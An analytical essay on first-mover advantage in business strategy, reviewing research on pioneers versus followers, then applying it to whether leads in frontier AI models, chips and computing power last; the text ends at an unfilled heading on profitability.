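# First-mover advantage and the dispute over AI leads

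## What can a first mover gain, and what can it lose?

First-mover advantage is the benefit a firm gets from entering a market, or reaching a technology, before its rivals. The idea comes from business strategy and industrial economics, and people now use it to argue about whether a company or country ahead in artificial intelligence will stay ahead. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants routinely told firms to be first, build market share and lock in customers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Two Stanford academics, the industrial economist Marvin Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery, thought the claim needed proof. Their *First-mover advantages* (1988), a critical survey of existing theory and evidence published in the *Strategic Management Journal*, attributes the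 gains from going first to technological leadership, securing scarce assets before rivals do, and buyers' switching costs. It also finds that first movers can lose out because followers free-ride on their investments and can wait until uncertainty is resolved, because technology shifts, and because incumbents are slow to adapt.

### Defining "first" and "advantage"

A firm can be first to develop a technology, first to sell a product that uses it, or first to build a market for that product, and these are often different firms. Lieberman and Montgomery, in their 2012 handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, say the standard test is product introduction, so the first mover is the firm, or the handful of firms, that first enters a new market with a commercial product. The answer still depends on how the market is defined. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis classed Xerox as a follower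 in copiers, but Lieberman and Montgomery object that it pioneered plain-paper copiers and that Golder and Tellis defined the market too broadly.

The 1988 article defines advantage as economic profit, meaning profit above the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. If a pioneer invests $100 million that could earn 10% elsewhere, it has to make more than $10 million a year to gain an advantage. Most studies use market share instead because it is easier to measure, but it is a poor proxy for profit. The first firm in a new market holds all of it for a while, however badly the venture goes. It can also keep share afterwards by advertising and cutting prices until no profit is left. By 2012 Lieberman and Montgomery had broadened the definition to include share and survival, though they still called economic profit the ultimate reward.

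### Where the gains come from

An early firm can get ahead on cost or on knowledge. The cost advantage comes from the learning curve. People get better at making a thing by making it, so unit cost falls as cumulative output grows. The early firm has made more units, so its costs are lower and it can charge less, sell more and gain further experience. This advantage lasts only while the learning stays inside the firm. The knowledge advantage comes from research that ends in a patent or a trade secret. In the 1988 article's example, Xerox used its patents on plain-paper copying to keep other manufacturers out.

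Patents protected Xerox better than they protect most firms. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 1984 finding by Richard Levin and colleagues that learning curves and lead time protected innovators in many industries, and patents in relatively few. Scherer (2015) cites a survey of 100 US companies by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which found that only about 14% of the inventions they had introduced would not have been developed without patent protection. Scherer takes the weakness of patents as a reason to measure the other first-mover advantages that keep firms investing.

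Preemption means taking scarce assets, such as inputs or locations, before rivals can. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of nickel. The high-grade deposits lay in one area, and the first company there secured nearly the whole supply, then dominated world production for decades. Wal-Mart preempted locations by opening discount stores in small southern US towns that its competitors had thought unprofitable, and a town with one such store could seldom support a second. A first mover gains from such purchases only if it pays less than the asset turns out to be worth, so it has to know or guess something the seller does not.

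A pioneer can also deter rivals by building enough plant capacity to lower the price they can expect after entering. Suppose a market can absorb 100 units at a price that covers costs, and the smallest efficient plant makes 30. A pioneer that has already built capacity for 90, and can't recover its money by closing, will keep producing. An entrant's 30 units would bring the total to 120 and push the price below cost, so the entrant stays away. If demand grows to 150, the market has room for both, and the pioneer's capacity no longer deters entry.

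Lieberman, in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010), judged that preempting resources "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". Two years later, Lieberman and Montgomery suggested that the most important kind of preemption may be gaining a place in buyers' minds.

Switching costs are what a buyer loses in money, time or learning by changing supplier, and they protect whoever sold to that buyer first. A company that has trained its staff on one supplier's machines and bought software for them will not switch to a slightly better machine. Sellers also create these costs by contract, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programmes.

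Doubt about quality can also keep a buyer with the first brand. Someone who has tried it knows that it works. A later brand might be better or might fail, and the buyer can find out only by paying for it. It is therefore rational to stay unless the newcomer offers a discount large enough to justify the risk. Lieberman and Montgomery cite prescription drugs, where pioneering brands kept most of the market against cheaper late arrivals. But habit and switching costs hold only the customers whom the first mover has already won. In a market that doubles every year, half the buyers are new and lose nothing by choosing another brand.

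### Free-riding, and a learning curve with a leak

In the abstract of their 1988 article, Lieberman and Montgomery describe a pioneer's disadvantages as essentially the advantages that late entrants enjoy. The most direct is free-riding. A pioneer pays for research, infrastructure, and teaching buyers what the product is for, and followers get part of that for nothing. Know-how spreads when employees change jobs, engineers publish or talk, and rivals take the product apart. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Mansfield's finding that imitators still had to spend about 65% of the pioneer's costs to duplicate a patented innovation, and that they had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. The other 40% went longer without being duplicated. But Mansfield also found that the details of new products and processes tended to leak within a year. Lieberman's study of 39 chemical processing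 industries found that followers could enter late, despite strong learning curves, because process technology had spread.

Leakage of this kind eats away at technological leadership in particular. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that unit cost falls by 20% each time a firm's experience doubles. If *H* is experience, counted in units made, and *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

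$$C(H) = C_1 H^{-b}, \qquad 2^{-b} = 0.8, \qquad b \approx 0.32$$

The leader has made 400 units and the follower 100, so the leader is two doublings ahead. Each doubling cuts the cost of a unit by 20%, so a unit that costs the follower $100 costs the leader $64 (0.8 × 0.8 × $100).

If half of the leader's experience reaches the follower, the follower works with the equivalent of 100 + 200 = 300 units. The ratio of costs becomes (400/300)^0.32, or about 1.10. Without making any more units, the follower has cut its unit cost from $100 to about $70.

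The cost advantage shrinks even without a leak if the follower keeps pace. If each firm makes another 400 units, for totals of 800 and 500, the cost ratio falls from 1.56 to 1.16. The advantage depends on the ratio of the two firms' experience, not the gap between them, so a leader that wants to keep its 1.56 must keep making four units for every one of the follower's.

Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how much learning leaks between chipmakers, using seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Learning rates averaged 20%, and a firm learned three times as much from each unit it made as from each unit another firm made. If each firm in the illustration also learns a third as much from the other's units as from its own, the follower's costs are about 1.22 times the leader's, a real handicap but less than half the original one.

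Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, included a similar leakage term in their cost equation. They fitted it to 17,089 survey responses about orders placed between 2004 and 2019 with chip foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. They estimated a learning rate of around 22% and found strong spillovers across borders. When they left the spillovers out, the estimated learning was much weaker. They suspect that much of the leakage happens through licensing, joint research, hiring, and customers and suppliers who deal with several foundries. Firms can choose not to do most of these things, so a leader has some control over how much leaks.

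### Uncertainty, new technology and inertia

By waiting, a follower can learn from what happens to earlier entrants. In many industries, firms try several designs until most buyers settle on one, which researchers call the dominant design. A follower that enters at that point avoids the failed experiments. This weakens preemption most, because the pioneer has to choose its sites, inputs and plant before anyone knows which ones will matter, and it may end up owning the wrong ones.

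A pioneer can also have a good product and fail because the products it depends on aren't ready. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Adner and Kapoor's study of companies that make photolithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto chips. Firms that pioneered a new generation of tools failed when the masks and light-sensitive coatings, which other companies supplied, still had technical problems.

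An established company with factories and distribution in place can wait, watching the early market and entering as growth takes off. A start-up has no such assets to bring in later, and Lieberman thinks it may do better to enter first and perhaps sell itself to a larger firm.

A shift in technology can erode a pioneer's advantages. When buyers move to a new method, the pioneer's patents on the old one and years of practice at it lose their value. Switching costs no longer hold buyers either, because those who must retrain anyway can choose a new supplier. Transitron, a semiconductor maker, paid too little attention as silicon replaced germanium, and American Viscose failed to see that polyester could replace rayon. Lieberman and Montgomery attribute such lapses partly to timing, because the new technology often develops while sales of the old one are still growing fast and the pioneer sees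 no sign of trouble.

How much of its advantage the leader loses depends on how much of its old experience still applies. Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries carried learning over from one chip technology to another. They mention the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, whose long experience with earlier chips made the newest ones easier to produce. A new product generation may therefore leave the leader with most of its advantage, while a change of material or principle would not.

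A pioneer can also lose its lead through its own inertia, because the assets that once kept rivals out give it reasons not to change. It is reluctant to scrap the large plant that deterred entry, and its loyal customers are used to buying the old product. Part of the reason is financial and applies even when managers aren't complacent. If an incumbent earns $10 million a year from an old product, replacing it with one that earns $12 million brings in only $2 million more, while a newcomer would gain the whole $12 million. Organisations also grow rigid and misjudge technologies that look inferior at first. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer with great success, but failed when personal computers took over the market.

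### Why skill and luck come first

These mechanisms apply to a firm that is already ahead, so they do not explain how it got there. In Lieberman and Montgomery's account, a firm first gets a head start through better resources, better foresight or luck. Patents, preemption or switching costs can then turn that head start into profit.

Samsung entered successive generations of memory chips first, earned high profits while it had few competitors, and invested the money in the next generation. It could do so only because it had already built strong technical capabilities, with a large injection of outside resources. A firm without those capabilities would not have got the same result by going first, and Samsung might have done well from second place. The skill that makes a firm early also makes it profitable, so a simple comparison of pioneers with followers overstates the benefit of going first.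 Economists call this problem endogeneity.

If all firms were equally able and could all see the prize for being first, each would spend more and more to win it, until the cost used up the prize. A firm can therefore earn a profit above its cost of capital only if it has the skill or luck to get there more cheaply than the others, see the opportunity before they do, or be in the right place.

### Network effects and winner-take-all markets

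Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects to their 1988 list ten years later, as a fourth source of advantage. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as a telephone system or an online marketplace does. Lieberman likens the result to a switching cost, because buyers come to prefer whichever product has become the standard.

Suppose each additional user makes a service worth one cent more to every other user. If one service has 900 users and its rival has 100, the rival has to be $8 better or $8 cheaper to attract the next user. Each person who picks the larger service widens the gap, and the market can tip until one firm has nearly all the users. In such a winner-take-all market, the leader captures almost all the gains and rivals cannot recover.

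Many markets with network effects never tip. Tastes may differ enough that some people prefer the rival's design by more than $8, so the rival keeps them. Users who can easily belong to both services lose nothing by joining the smaller one. Compatibility matters most, because if users of one service can reach users of the other, both offer a network of 1,000 and the $8 gap disappears.

Even when a market tips, it tips towards the firm with the most users, which may not be the first to enter. Facebook was a follower, as UCLA Anderson Review points out. Even a fast follower would find a large network hard to attack, but the pioneer of a new kind of platform has to guess what people will want from it and has trouble changing course after a wrong guess.

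Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study by Srinivasan and colleagues of 45 office products and consumer durables, which found that network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival but lengthened it for larger pioneers and for those with more radical or technologically intense products. Wang and colleagues later traced part of the difference to compatibility. Strong network effects helped pioneers whose products worked with the previous generation but not with current rivals' products. Such a pioneer inherits existing users and does not have to share them with rivals. Stronger network effects eroded the advantage of pioneers whose products worked with rivals' products but not with the previous generation.

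The original CBS colour television system failed largely because it was incompatible with black-and-white television. It could not receive the black-and-white programmes already on the air, and the black-and-white sets in people's homes could not receive CBS's colour broadcasts. Colour television took off only when RCA brought out a compatible system.

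## Have first movers done better than followers?

Until the early 1990s, most evidence favoured pioneers, as Golder and Tellis acknowledged in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) before challenging it. Much of it came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database of companies' reports on their own business units. In consumer goods, pioneers in PIMS held 29% of their markets on average, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. The trade magazine *Advertising Age* also found that 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983.

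But PIMS left out firms that had failed, and it relied on one person in each business to say whether the business had been "one of the pioneers". About 52% said yes, including several competitors in the same market.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis used accounts written while each market was taking shape to find out who had been first. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Memory is a poor guide to who came first. In the 1960s, *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's a pioneer in restaurant franchising, though most people would now think of McDonald's. Chux sold disposable nappies in 1950, 11 years before Pampers.

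Golder and Tellis analysed the pioneers' performance in 36 of the categories. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had ended. Pioneers had an average market share of 10%, counting failures as zero, and only 11% still led their markets. In markets that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years. One of the samples came from *Advertising Age*'s list of long-lived leaders and another from markets with famous pioneers, so the choice of markets should, if anything, have made pioneers look more successful.

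Survivor bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Suppose ten markets each have one pioneer and one follower. Five pioneers fail, and the other five each hold 30% of their markets. One follower fails, and the other nine each hold 20%. A researcher who looks only at surviving firms finds the pioneers ahead, with an average share of 30% to the followers' 20%. Counting each failed firm as 0% puts the followers ahead, 18% to 15%.

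The result reverses only because more pioneers failed than followers. If five followers had failed too, their average would be 10%, and the pioneers would still be ahead. Golder and Tellis compared pioneers with "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly, but did not measure how often followers in general fail. Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%. But a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded, so this comparison makes later entry look better than it was.

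*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, makes a fairer comparison, between pioneers and early followers in industrial goods businesses. The 184 pioneers whose new product was an incremental improvement survived at a significantly higher rate than the 298 early followers, but when the product was really new, the 55 pioneers had no significant survival advantage over the 101 early followers. Pioneers often fail, but it's much less clear that they fail more often than early followers.

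### Market share, profit and time

*Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) pooled earlier tests to examine whether researchers' methods had shaped the results. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) reports that 54 of the 66 tests in that analysis favoured first movers, but *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) gives the sample as 90 tests from 22 studies.

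VanderWerf and Mahon examined four practices in tests of first-mover advantage: measuring success by market share, picking particular industries to study, ignoring how strong the entrants were as competitors, and leaving out firms that had failed. A test that used all four had an estimated 99% chance of finding an advantage. The chance fell to 8% for a test that used none, which is no more than random error could produce. Using market share made a large difference to the results, but leaving out failed firms made little, which would make sense if followers fail about as often as pioneers do.

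Pioneers may still profit from moving first, because profits vary for many reasons and a test can easily miss a modest effect. But other studies also show a contrast between market share and profit. Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 chapter cites a study of money market funds, a business that rivals can enter and copy very easily. The first fund of its kind still averaged 29.2% of its market, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. The chapter also cites Cui and Lui's study of 4,480 firms in China, which found a small advantage in share for pioneers and little evidence of one in profit.

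Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that, on average, pioneers in both consumer and industrial goods earned less than later entrants in the long run. Customers favoured the pioneers, but the pioneers' higher costs outweighed the benefit. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry-timing strategies*, describe a later study in which Boulding and Christen traced those higher costs to imitation by rivals, "vintage effects" (being stuck with older technology) and the pioneer's focus on demand.

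Pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years, before the disadvantage appeared. Some kept their advantage for longer, helped by patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives.

Going first can be the better choice even if it leads to a long-run disadvantage, because early profits are worth more than later ones. Suppose a pioneer earns $1 million a year more than a follower for 13 years, then $1 million a year less forever. If investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the gains would be worth $7.1 million at the start and the losses $2.9 million. Waiting would be better only if the annual losses were more than about two and a half times the annual gains.

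Pioneers' time without competitors shrank during the twentieth century. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Lieberman and Montgomery cite work showing that a pioneer's market-share advantage is larger when rivals take longer to enter, and that it fades with time.

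### Do stronger firms go first?

Lieberman and Montgomery speculated in 1988 that first movers might be "intrinsically stronger" than followers, which would make going first look better than it is. Robinson, Fornell and Sullivan tested the idea in 1992 on a sample of 171 entrants at different stages of their markets' development, mostly new ventures by large American companies. The pioneers had different skills from the followers but not better ones overall. Firms that were good at marketing, or that could share manufacturing with their existing products, tended to enter later. Skill in research and development made no detectable difference to when firms entered, which surprised Lieberman and Montgomery. The sample did not include independent start-ups, where the pattern could be different.

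The larger and more experienced entrants to American television manufacturing came in early and dominated the industry from then on, according to a history by Klepper and Simons that Fosfuri and colleagues cite. They also cite a study of hard-disk makers by Franco and colleagues, which found that early entry helped only firms with strong technology. Technologically weak pioneers survived less often than other kinds of firm, including late entrants.

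Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok argued in 2023 that comparing pioneers with followers cannot show whether going first is an advantage. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they want researchers to compare how a pioneer did with how the same firm would have done had it not gone first. If a pioneer earns $12 million and its follower earns $8 million, going first seems to be worth $4 million. But if the pioneer would have earned $13 million by entering second, going first cost it $1 million. Researchers can't observe the $13 million, so they have to estimate it, perhaps from similar firms that entered later, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those firms match the pioneer.

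### Resources, including the wrong ones

By 1998, Lieberman and Montgomery thought research on entry timing needed a theory of what firms bring to a market, so they turned to the resource-based view, which explains a firm's performance largely by its resources and capabilities. Resources are the firm's assets, such as plant, patents, brands and the skills of individual employees. Capabilities are what its people can do as a group, such as manufacturing cheaply or running a sales network.

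Lieberman and Montgomery thought first-mover research and the resource-based view could each address the other's weaknesses. Critics complained that the resource-based view had little evidence behind it, especially about how resources change over time, and studies of market entry could supply some. First-mover research had plenty of findings, but Lieberman and Montgomery still feared that the concept of first-mover advantage was too general to be useful. Using the resource-based view, researchers could ask more specifically whether entering early helps a firm build better resources, and whether the resources a firm already has affect when it should enter.

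They answered yes to the first question, but said that pioneers often miss the best opportunities and acquire the "wrong" resources, which turn out to be worth little as the market develops. Even the right resources can be hard to keep. A pioneer can hire the best people first, for example, but they can leave. Other valuable resources, such as customers' preferences and habits, lie outside the firm.

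Lieberman and Montgomery thought pioneering suited firms that were good at developing new products, and waiting suited firms strong in marketing and manufacturing. The early computer industry shows how quickly a well-resourced follower can take over. Remington-Rand sold the first commercial mainframe in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and, by Golder and Tellis's account, dominated the market by 1955.

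Lieberman and Montgomery suspected that the advantages of following might matter as much as those of leading, and complained that researchers had only recently begun to study followers' advantages. They also concluded that price and advertising affected performance more than order of entry did, which gives a follower with money a way to catch up.

In their 2012 chapter, Lieberman and Montgomery say that a fast follower still has to invest in research and build the necessary skills well before it enters, or it won't be able to use the lessons of the pioneer's experience. It may also wait too long and find the pioneer entrenched or the market full of strong rivals.

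### Where markets and technology change slowly

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla looked at the market around the firm. In a 2005 article and a fuller theoretical paper in 2007, they argued that a pioneer's prospects depend on how fast the technology improves and how fast the market grows and changes. Lieberman and Montgomery summarise the four combinations:

| Technology | Market | Example | Pioneer's prospects |
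|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Scotch tape | A lasting advantage, if something such as a patent or switching costs protects it |
| Slow | Fast | Sewing machines | Good, if the pioneer can serve each new group of buyers |
| Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | Poor, even in the short term |
| Fast | Fast | Personal computers | Little chance of a lasting advantage, perhaps a quick profit |

Followers benefit from fast technological change because they can start with the newer method. They also benefit from fast market growth because new buyers have no tie to the pioneer, and the pioneer may lack the capacity to serve them all.

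The examples are only illustrations, and deciding who was first is a problem for them too. Golder and Tellis found that four firms were selling sewing machines in 1849, two years before Singer, the eventual leader, did.

Gomez and colleagues tested the argument on European mobile phone operators as they moved from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. Their data covered 65 companies in 19 countries from 1998 to 2008. The industry suited the question because the order of entry was clear and 3G was a common standard that every operator could adopt. They counted the first operator in each country as the first mover, or the first two if they entered within six months of each other.

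Pioneers started out far more profitable than followers, but their lead shrank. Early in the period, their operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation averaged 37% of sales, against 4% for followers. By 2008 the figures were 39% and 28%. In the statistical model, which also allowed for the number of competitors and each firm's past results, the pioneers' edge in profit margin fell from 4.44 percentage points to 1.58 after 3G arrived. These edges build up over time, because the model carries 72% of one period's margin into the next. If conditions stayed constant, they would grow into lasting gaps of about 16 and 6 points.

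The effect on market share was weaker. Gomez and colleagues report that the pioneers' advantage fell from 1.39 points to 1.27. The 1.27 seems to include a gain that 3G also brought to followers, and without that gain the advantage falls to about 0.94. Fast market growth also slightly reduced the pioneers' share advantage but had no significant effect on their profit advantage.

So the pioneers' advantage shrank but did not vanish. But followers were catching up throughout the decade, so some of the decline attributed to 3G in the model may have come from that longer trend. Mobile networks also have features, such as licensing, that many markets lack.

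Other studies support the claim about technology better than the claim about market growth. Fosfuri and colleagues cite several in which rapid technological change made it very hard for early entrants to keep an advantage. They also cite one that found no first-mover advantage in security software, a turbulent industry. The evidence on growth conflicts. In Cui and Lui's Chinese data, pioneers in fast-growing industries did better on market share, the opposite of what Suarez and Lanzolla would predict.

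### What remained unresolved

In 2013, in their last work together, Lieberman and Montgomery wrote of "several elephants in the room that nobody wants to talk about". Researchers still disagreed about what counted as a market or a first mover, and about how long an advantage had to last. Their data was biased, and their samples missed some important firms. Lieberman had run into the same problems when he tried to study the internet companies of the 1990s. He could not decide, for instance, whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover, and he gave the project up.

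Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026 that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". The published comparisons of survival don't support so harsh a judgment, but he believes the data still leave out failed pioneers. He thinks industry giants should probably be fast followers, while a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market or a niche within one. He also said that being first is better "in some circumstances" and that luck plays a larger part than researchers like to admit.

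## Do leads in frontier AI last?

People who argue about leads in AI often treat three questions as one: whether a company or country that is ahead stays ahead, whether being ahead makes money, and whether it makes a country more powerful. The answers can differ. A company could stay ahead for years without earning back what it spends, and a country could have the best models while a rival gets more use out of slightly worse ones.

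### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

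These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Lags measured at release show little trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

The followers are further behind on other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January, compared with the three-month average it reported in October 2025. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven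 months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that kind, but followers may be keeping up better on short tasks than on long ones.

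The size of a measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so I expect the private tests to be more accurate.

Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer. But followers also hold models back. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights.

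No single company has a lasting lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini close behind. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record. OpenAI released the first mass-market chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2022, but Anthropic and Google have since caught up. The gap between a few American companies and the developers of open-weight models has lasted.

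### What a few months are worth

The value of a three-month lead depends on how fast the frontier moves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of the tasks AI can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person needs, and they count the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. As an illustration, suppose that a follower is three months behind on this measure. The leader can then do tasks longer by a factor of

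$$2^{3/3.6} \approx 1.8$$

If the leader can do a 20-hour task, the follower can do one of about 11 hours. After another 3.6 months, the leader can do a 40-hour task and the follower a 22-hour one. Both have doubled, so the difference between them has also doubled, from about 9 hours to about 18. When a chipmaker matches its rival's output, the ratio between their experience gradually falls towards 1, but here the ratio stays at 1.8 for as long as the doubling continues. If the follower were six and a half months behind, the ratio would be 3.5.

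The illustration combines a lag from one test with a growth rate from another, and hours measure difficulty unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A factor of 1.8 in task length may therefore mean a large difference in ability at some lengths and a small one at others.

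A lead of a few months can be useful to somebody who has a plan for it, even if everyone knows it will end. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber exploits on its own, and gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model also had strong abilities of this kind, and that attackers could bypass its safeguards at least 64% of the time in simulated tests. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has called this sort of interval an "adaptation buffer", meaning time to prepare before a capability spreads.

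### Can a leader keep its know-how?

The technological leadership that Lieberman and Montgomery described lasts only while knowledge stays inside the firm. In the CSET brief *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) thought better algorithms were unlikely to give the United States or China a lasting advantage, because AI researchers worked fairly openly and shared their tools.

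The leading companies are now much more secretive. METR, where Kinniment and colleagues work, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Followers have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier, so the 2020 forecast has held up better than the reason given for it.

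Know-how still spreads between companies when researchers change employers or start rival companies, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Open-weight developers also publish their models, so other followers can study and build on them.

A follower can also learn from the leader's product through distillation. The follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This avoids much of the trial and error the leader needed to get good answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek demonstrated the method with its own model, DeepSeek-R1. It trained small open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and their reasoning improved greatly.

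Distillation works only once the leader's model exists and the follower can query it, so a company that relied on distillation alone would always be behind. A leader can restrict access to its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview to prevent misuse. But it earns little from a model that few people can use, and any customer it admits could use that access to distill the model.

The measured lags don't show how much of the catching up comes from distillation and how much from the followers' own research. If followers mostly copy, leaders could widen the gap by guarding their models' outputs. But if Moonshot and Z.ai would have caught up without copying, guarding the outputs would cost the leaders sales and gain them little.

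### Chips, data centres and power

Imbrie and colleagues were more confident about hardware. They credited American companies with a first-mover advantage in advanced chips because they had nearly half of a $469 billion world market in 2018. Market share is weak evidence of one, but they also pointed to technology that rivals had failed to copy. China had been trying for almost 20 years to develop alternatives to the standard x86 processor, and these were still well behind. Almost all the companies that made chipmaking equipment were American, Dutch or Japanese. When the United States cut off the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, the company virtually had to stop production.

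In October 2022 the US government went much further and restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It has changed the rules several times since. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

America has about seven times as much of the new computing power as China, and its best models are some months ahead of China's best open-weight model. Sceptics of export controls can fairly say that a huge advantage in chips has produced a modest one in capability. Supporters can reply that there might have been no gap without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, which is the same difficulty that Cirik and Makadok raised about comparing pioneers with followers. Counting chips by location also leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies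 rent abroad.

A company would find it hard to preempt its rivals just by buying AI chips early, because the supply is growing so fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that pace holds, the next nine months will add about as much capacity as all the earlier years combined. A company that owned every AI chip today and bought no more would own only about half of the total nine months from now. To stay ahead in computing power, a leader has to keep outbidding everyone else for new chips.

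Data centres and energy supplies are harder to expand quickly. A large site may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid, so a company that already has one has an advantage over rivals that can't get one quickly. This helps an American company more against other American companies than against China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

In its 2028 scenarios, Anthropic argues that policy can preserve America's lead in computing power. There is a good case for this, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories and governments can stop shipments, whereas ideas can be emailed across borders. Fast growth in chip supply also helps, since if a country is cut off from new chips, its old stock soon matters little by comparison. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese developers.

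Imbrie and colleagues had already set out much of the reply. They wrote that where substitutes existed, China had usually found a way round American controls quickly, and that overusing the controls could help foreign competitors or push American companies to move abroad. In another CSET brief, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) adds that the controls give China a strong incentive to look for disruptive innovations that need fewer of the restricted chips. Anthropic's side can answer that substitutes have been hardest to find for advanced chips.

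A shortage of computing power does hurt followers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. The company had already planned to release the model's weights, which would let other organisations run it on their own machines and so help Moonshot reach users it couldn't serve itself.

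### Are customers and their data locked in?

A programmer who pays for a model by the amount of text it processes can switch suppliers in minutes. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying Moonshot's model on the day it was released. Its interface was compatible with OpenAI's, and Willison set up an existing tool to use it by entering Moonshot's web address, an access key and the model's name. The model was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

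But this was one person sending a test prompt. A bank that has connected a model to its records, checked its security and trained its staff has more to lose by switching to another. Corrigan describes how large companies could also use their control of computing infrastructure, training data, models and distribution to decide which AI products reach the market. Someone whose office software already includes an assistant may never look for a better one.

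User data could give leaders a further advantage. If a company can train its models on feedback from users, more users make a better model, which attracts more users, as in a network effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. An open-weight developer gets much less of it because other organisations run its model on their own computers and don't have to send any data back. This feedback loop is the most plausible way I can see for today's short leads to become longer, but it is still a forecast, and several closed companies have enough users to attempt it.

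### Does a lead make money?

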